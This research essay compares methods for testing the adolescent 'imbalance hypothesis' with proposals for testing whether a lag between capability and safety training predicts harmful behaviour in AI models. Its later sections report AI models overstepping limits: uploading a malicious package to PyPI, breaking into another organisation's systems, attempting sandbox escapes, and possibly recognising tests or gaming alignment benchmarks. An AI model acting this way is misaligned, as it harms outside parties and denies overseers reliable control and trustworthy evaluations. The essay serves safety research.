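A model this small could write only very short programs and might not show effects that appear in larger models. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the advantage of early training on moral dilemmas was only about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 at the larger scale. If the small experiment finds no effect of timing, researchers should repeat at least the usual and reverse orders with a larger model before concluding that the order of lessons doesn't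 matter.

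## Testing whether the gap predicts harmful behaviour

The experiment with four groups could show why refusal arrives late in a training run, but not whether the delay does any harm. The corresponding claim in research on adolescents is the imbalance hypothesis, that the size of the gap between sensation seeking and self-control predicts how many risks a teenager takes. Many studies claimed to support it. In 2019, *Mind the gap* reviewed their statistics and concluded that the two most common methods did not really test it.

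### Three adolescents with the same gap

The simplest method estimates a separate effect for each trait. Suppose a study finds that thrill-seeking teenagers drink more, and that teenagers with poor self-control also drink more. Both findings could be true even if the gap between the traits made no difference, because the method never compares each teenager's scores on the two traits.

Other researchers add an interaction, so that the effect of sensation seeking can depend on self-control. In one study, sensation seeking at 16 was related to alcohol and cannabis use only among adolescents who had poor self-control at 11. This approach is closer to the theory, but *Mind the gap* uses three imaginary adolescents to show that an interaction doesn't measure the gap. The adolescents' scores are standardised, so 0 is average.

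| | Sensation seeking | Self-control | Gap | Risk, interaction model | Risk, difference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Bob | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Barbara | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Writing *E* for sensation seeking and *K* for self-control, the two models are

interaction: risk = 0.50 + 0.30*E* − 0.15*K* − 0.05*EK*

difference: risk = 0.50 + 0.30|*E* − *K*|

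If only the gap matters, all three should have the same risk, as they do in the difference model. In the interaction model, Bill's risk is more than 50% higher than Barbara's.

The example is a weaker argument against interaction terms than it appears. Most of the spread in the predictions comes from the unequal weights on the two traits, 0.30 and −0.15. Without the interaction term, the predictions would be even further apart, at 0.77, 0.58 and 0.46. The imbalance hypothesis also requires Bill and Barbara to have the same risk, and the example can't show that they do. Because the difference model ignores the sign of the gap, it also assigns a risk of 0.59 to an adolescent whose self-control exceeds her sensation seeking by 0.30. The theory predicts extra risk only when sensation seeking exceeds self-control, so a test should keep the sign.

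The review considered a simple difference the best of the three methods in use, although its reliability is often poor. Subtracting one trait from the other assumes that they have equal and opposite effects. One study of people aged 12 to 28 checked this and found effects on deviant behaviour of 0.23 for sensation seeking and −0.25 for impulse control, so combining the two traits into one score lost little information. But like nearly all the studies in the review, it could not track the gap as people grew up, although the theory is about a gap that opens and then closes.

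### Following the gap over time

*Mind the gap* recommends two methods for studies that test the same people repeatedly. The first is to calculate a latent difference score. Researchers split each test into several parts, estimate the trait the parts share, which removes much of the measurement error, and subtract one estimated trait from the other. The second method repeats this calculation at several ages to give each person a starting gap and a rate of change. Researchers can then check whether either is related to later behaviour.

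A growth mixture model sorts people into groups whose traits develop along similar curves. Researchers can then compare the groups' behaviour. This can reveal a minority with an unusually large gap, which an average would hide. However, the groups often do not reappear in new samples, and researchers must partly rely on judgement to choose how many groups to use.

The researchers tried both methods on 387 adolescents from western New York. At ages 12, 13 and 14, the adolescents did a task that measured how quickly they could stop a response they had already started. Another task measured how much faster they reacted when they could earn a reward. The researchers tracked their alcohol and marijuana use until they were 20, by which time the share who had drunk alcohol in the past year had risen from 7% to 76%.

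The gap shrank between ages 12 and 14, when the theory predicts it should grow. Neither its initial size nor its rate of change was significantly related to alcohol or marijuana use. The growth mixture model divided the adolescents into two groups, and the smaller one (11%) had a larger gap at 12 and 13. In both groups, self-control had overtaken sensitivity to reward by 14, and the groups did not differ significantly in later substance use.

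The study could have missed a small effect, and it stopped measuring the gap at 14, just as the period of greatest risk was expected to begin. But the tasks had been informative in earlier work with the same adolescents, which found that those whose sensitivity to reward grew faster also increased their substance use faster, and that poor self-control combined with high sensitivity to reward predicted delinquency. The researchers tentatively suggested that methods that measure the gap poorly can appear to support the hypothesis when better methods do not.

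### Two larger studies

Two studies published in 2021 used larger samples and found more support for the hypothesis, though neither separated the effect of the gap from the effects of its parts. In *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, the group with the highest substance use had sensation seeking that always exceeded its impulse control. This group also had the highest sensation seeking and the lowest impulse control of the three groups, and the researchers acknowledged that this could explain the result without the gap. The group's gap narrowed with age, but there was no sign that its substance use fell or grew more slowly as a result.

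The other two groups provide a better comparison. At the start, impulse control exceeded sensation seeking by 0.37 points on a four-point scale in one group and by 0.02 in the other. If the gap determined risk, the first group should have used less of these substances. Its initial alcohol use was lower, but its tobacco and marijuana use were higher. The second group had higher impulse control, so the level of control predicted tobacco and marijuana use better than the gap did.

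Murray, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, studied 1,522 young people in Zurich at five ages from 11 to 20. They asked how many of seven kinds of delinquent act, such as fare dodging, vandalism and assault, each person had committed in the past year. Only 7.4% belonged to a group with a large gap and delinquency that peaked at about three kinds of act. Another 38.7% had a small gap and committed about one kind throughout, and the rest had no gap and committed even fewer. When the researchers analysed males and females separately, they found the high-delinquency pattern in 9.9% of the males and no equivalent group among the females. They concluded that dual systems theory describes a small, mostly male minority of adolescents.

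However, the researchers used delinquency as well as the two traits to form the groups. A group defined partly by high delinquency will have high delinquency, so the study describes a pattern but doesn't test whether the gap predicts delinquency.

The fitted curves also complicate the claim that a growing gap leads to offending. Between age 11 and its peak, the gap grew by about 1.8 points in the small-gap group but by only 1.0 in the high-delinquency group, on scales from 2 to 8. The high-delinquency group had the larger gap at the peak because its sensation seeking already exceeded its self-control at age 11, so its members seem to have differed from their peers before adolescence began.

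### What a gap can add to its two parts

Larger samples cannot remove a more basic problem. Suppose a researcher tries to predict harm *H* from capability *C*, safety *S* and the gap between them:

*H* = *a* + *bC* + *cS* + *d*(*C* − *S*)

Collecting the terms gives

*H* = *a* + (*b* + *d*)*C* + (*c* − *d*)*S*

The equation now contains only capability and safety, not the gap. The gap has no effect when *b* = 2, *c* = −1 and *d* = 0, but seems to matter a great deal when *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and *d* = 1. Both sets of values predict the same harm for every model, so no data could distinguish them. *Mind the gap* acknowledges that latent difference scores have this limitation too.

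In a linear model, "the gap causes harm" can only mean that capability increases harm and safety reduces it by the same amount per unit. Researchers can test this, but the result depends on the units they choose, because capability and safety have no common scale. For the gap to explain more than capability and safety do separately, the hypothesis has to predict a non-linear pattern.

One such pattern follows from what it takes to do harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, separately considers whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. If *p* is the probability of an attempt and *q* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, then

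*H* = *pq*

The report described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet rated its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both could be true under the formula. If attempts fell from 2% to 1% of opportunities while the success rate rose from 10% to 40%, the rate of harm would double from 0.2% to 0.4%.

This formula is an interaction, because capability matters more when a model is more willing to do harm. It also gives different predictions from a gap. For example, three models might succeed at a harmful act in 90%, 60% and 30% of attempts, and refrain from attempting it 60%, 30% and 0% of the time. The gap would be 30 points for each, but the rates of harm would be 36%, 42% and 30%. So an interaction may explain how AI models cause harm better than a gap does, although it is a poor test of the imbalance hypothesis.

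The interaction would disappear on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying *p* and *q* becomes adding their logarithms. But a developer needs to know how many harmful acts to expect, which is a reason to prefer the original scale here.

#### When a lag should matter

The same algebra applies to the lag *L*, because it is the difference between two dates. If a model already includes both dates as separate linear effects, adding the lag cannot improve its predictions. But there is a natural non-linear version. Checkpoints should be most dangerous after the capability arrives and before the safety behaviour does, and the length of that period is

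*W* = max(0, *L*)

*W* is 30 if refusal appears 30 points of training after the capability, and zero if refusal appears first, however early. A run in which refusal appears 30 points before the capability should therefore have the same number of dangerous checkpoints as one in which it appears 5 points before. If harm keeps falling as refusal appears further ahead of the capability, something other than *W* must be responsible.

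It is less clear why a lag should affect the finished model, which has both the capability and the safety behaviour. The lag would have to leave a lasting effect, perhaps because the model formed habits while it had the capability but not the safety behaviour. This explanation is speculative, but a study could refute it by finding that finished models with long and short lags behave equally well.

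### A prediction test for AI models

A study of whether the gap predicts harmful behaviour has to measure that behaviour outside the safety tests. If refusal scores on one benchmark predicted refusal scores on another, that might only mean the benchmarks were similar. Forbidden actions that a model takes during long agent tasks are a better measure.

Serious real incidents are too rare to use for this test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like the four cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in 2026 and found no others of similar severity. The study would therefore need simulated tasks in which models take forbidden actions often enough to compare their rates.

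The tasks should be long because a model's restraint can weaken as it works. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic later replayed parts of the transcript with a reminder to use only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A short test with clear instructions would have made the model look much more obedient than it was in practice.

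The researchers would measure capability and safety at earlier checkpoints, then count forbidden actions by the finished models. Using some of the training runs, they would fit four sets of predictions:

- from capability alone
- from safety alone
- from both, with separate effects
- from both, plus a non-linear term chosen in advance, such as *W* or the product of the two scores

They would then apply each to training runs not used for fitting. If the last set was no more accurate than the third, the gap would add nothing useful. They would have to fix the exact form of the non-linear term beforehand, because a researcher who tries enough formulas will probably find one that appears to work.

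The runs also need to have different lags. Runs that differ only in their random seeds may all have nearly the same lag, which would make it hard to test whether lag predicts harmful behaviour. Lags would vary more between developers, but a developer that introduces safety training early may also put more effort into it, and that effort could itself reduce harmful behaviour. The experiment with four groups avoids this problem by changing only the date when refusal training starts.

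The number of runs is the main practical limit. With 20 runs, the correlation between lag and harm has to be above about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a study of that size could detect only a strong relationship. Growth mixture models would need far more runs than anyone is likely to train. Latent difference scores would help less than they do in studies of adolescents, because researchers can already reduce measurement error by giving each checkpoint thousands of questions.

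### How well tests predicted behaviour in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the gap predicts harmful behaviour. The closest evidence comes from comparing the results of developers' pre-release safety tests with how their models later behaved.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its cybersecurity incidents. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since built tests that reproduce parts of the incidents, including an exercise of that kind and an ordinary technical task that a model can finish only by probing or breaking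 out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain its actions.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, security exercise | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox test and the security exercises both measure whether a model will overstep its limits to finish a task, but the rank correlation between them is zero. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic warns that the models' exact order depends on how its automated auditor works. But a gap that predicted one of these outcomes might not predict the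 other, so a study should measure several outcomes and name its main one in advance.

The rates are also poor predictors of behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. That is 21% (margin of error about 11% to 35%), compared with 82% in the simulated exercise. The two figures count different actions, and the automated auditor in the simulation tries to provoke bad behaviour.

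Newer Claude models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. In the simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

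#### Evidence from within training runs

Anthropic also tested some checkpoints for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence or rules that should stop it. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 was best. Opus 5's average improved from 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 late. However, the share of its training episodes that contained milder forms of biased reasoning was 2.7% at both points, so those episodes alone would not have shown the improvement. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild forms are related to the severe reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident.

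These results show that two measures of nearly the same safety problem can move differently during a training run, so a researcher would get a different gap depending on which measure they used. The results can't show a lag because they don't include a matching capability curve.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only one version's training included a few tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable, but now considers the decision a mistake.

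In a later experiment, Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's RL, which had an average biased-reasoning score of 5.2. Anthropic trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks than the original ones, and the score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Since the tasks were different, this doesn't show how the rejected version would have scored. But it is better evidence about causes than a comparison between separate models, because both branches began from the same checkpoint.

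The incident with the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 can't establish whether safety lagged behind capabilities or the reverse, because it involved a single checkpoint and there are no comparable tests of the finished model. The checkpoint accidentally made its target unreachable and then tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the testing software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into another organisation's systems. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the other three, partly because of those attempts to stop. Mythos 5 behaved worse, even though it was a released model.

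#### Low risk without strong evidence of safety

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant section of the risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the risk report's evidence was good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

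In terms of the formula *H* = *pq*, their judgement depended more on a low *q* than on a low *p*. A low estimate of harm is therefore weak evidence that safety has kept up with capability, and it may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The review was also limited because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although METR said that the company made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change.

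In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that an advanced AI system would work against human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. If it has, the measured gap will shrink while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Predictions based on the relationship between gap and harm in older runs would then underestimate the harm from newer ones, so researchers should recheck that relationship whenever the training changes.
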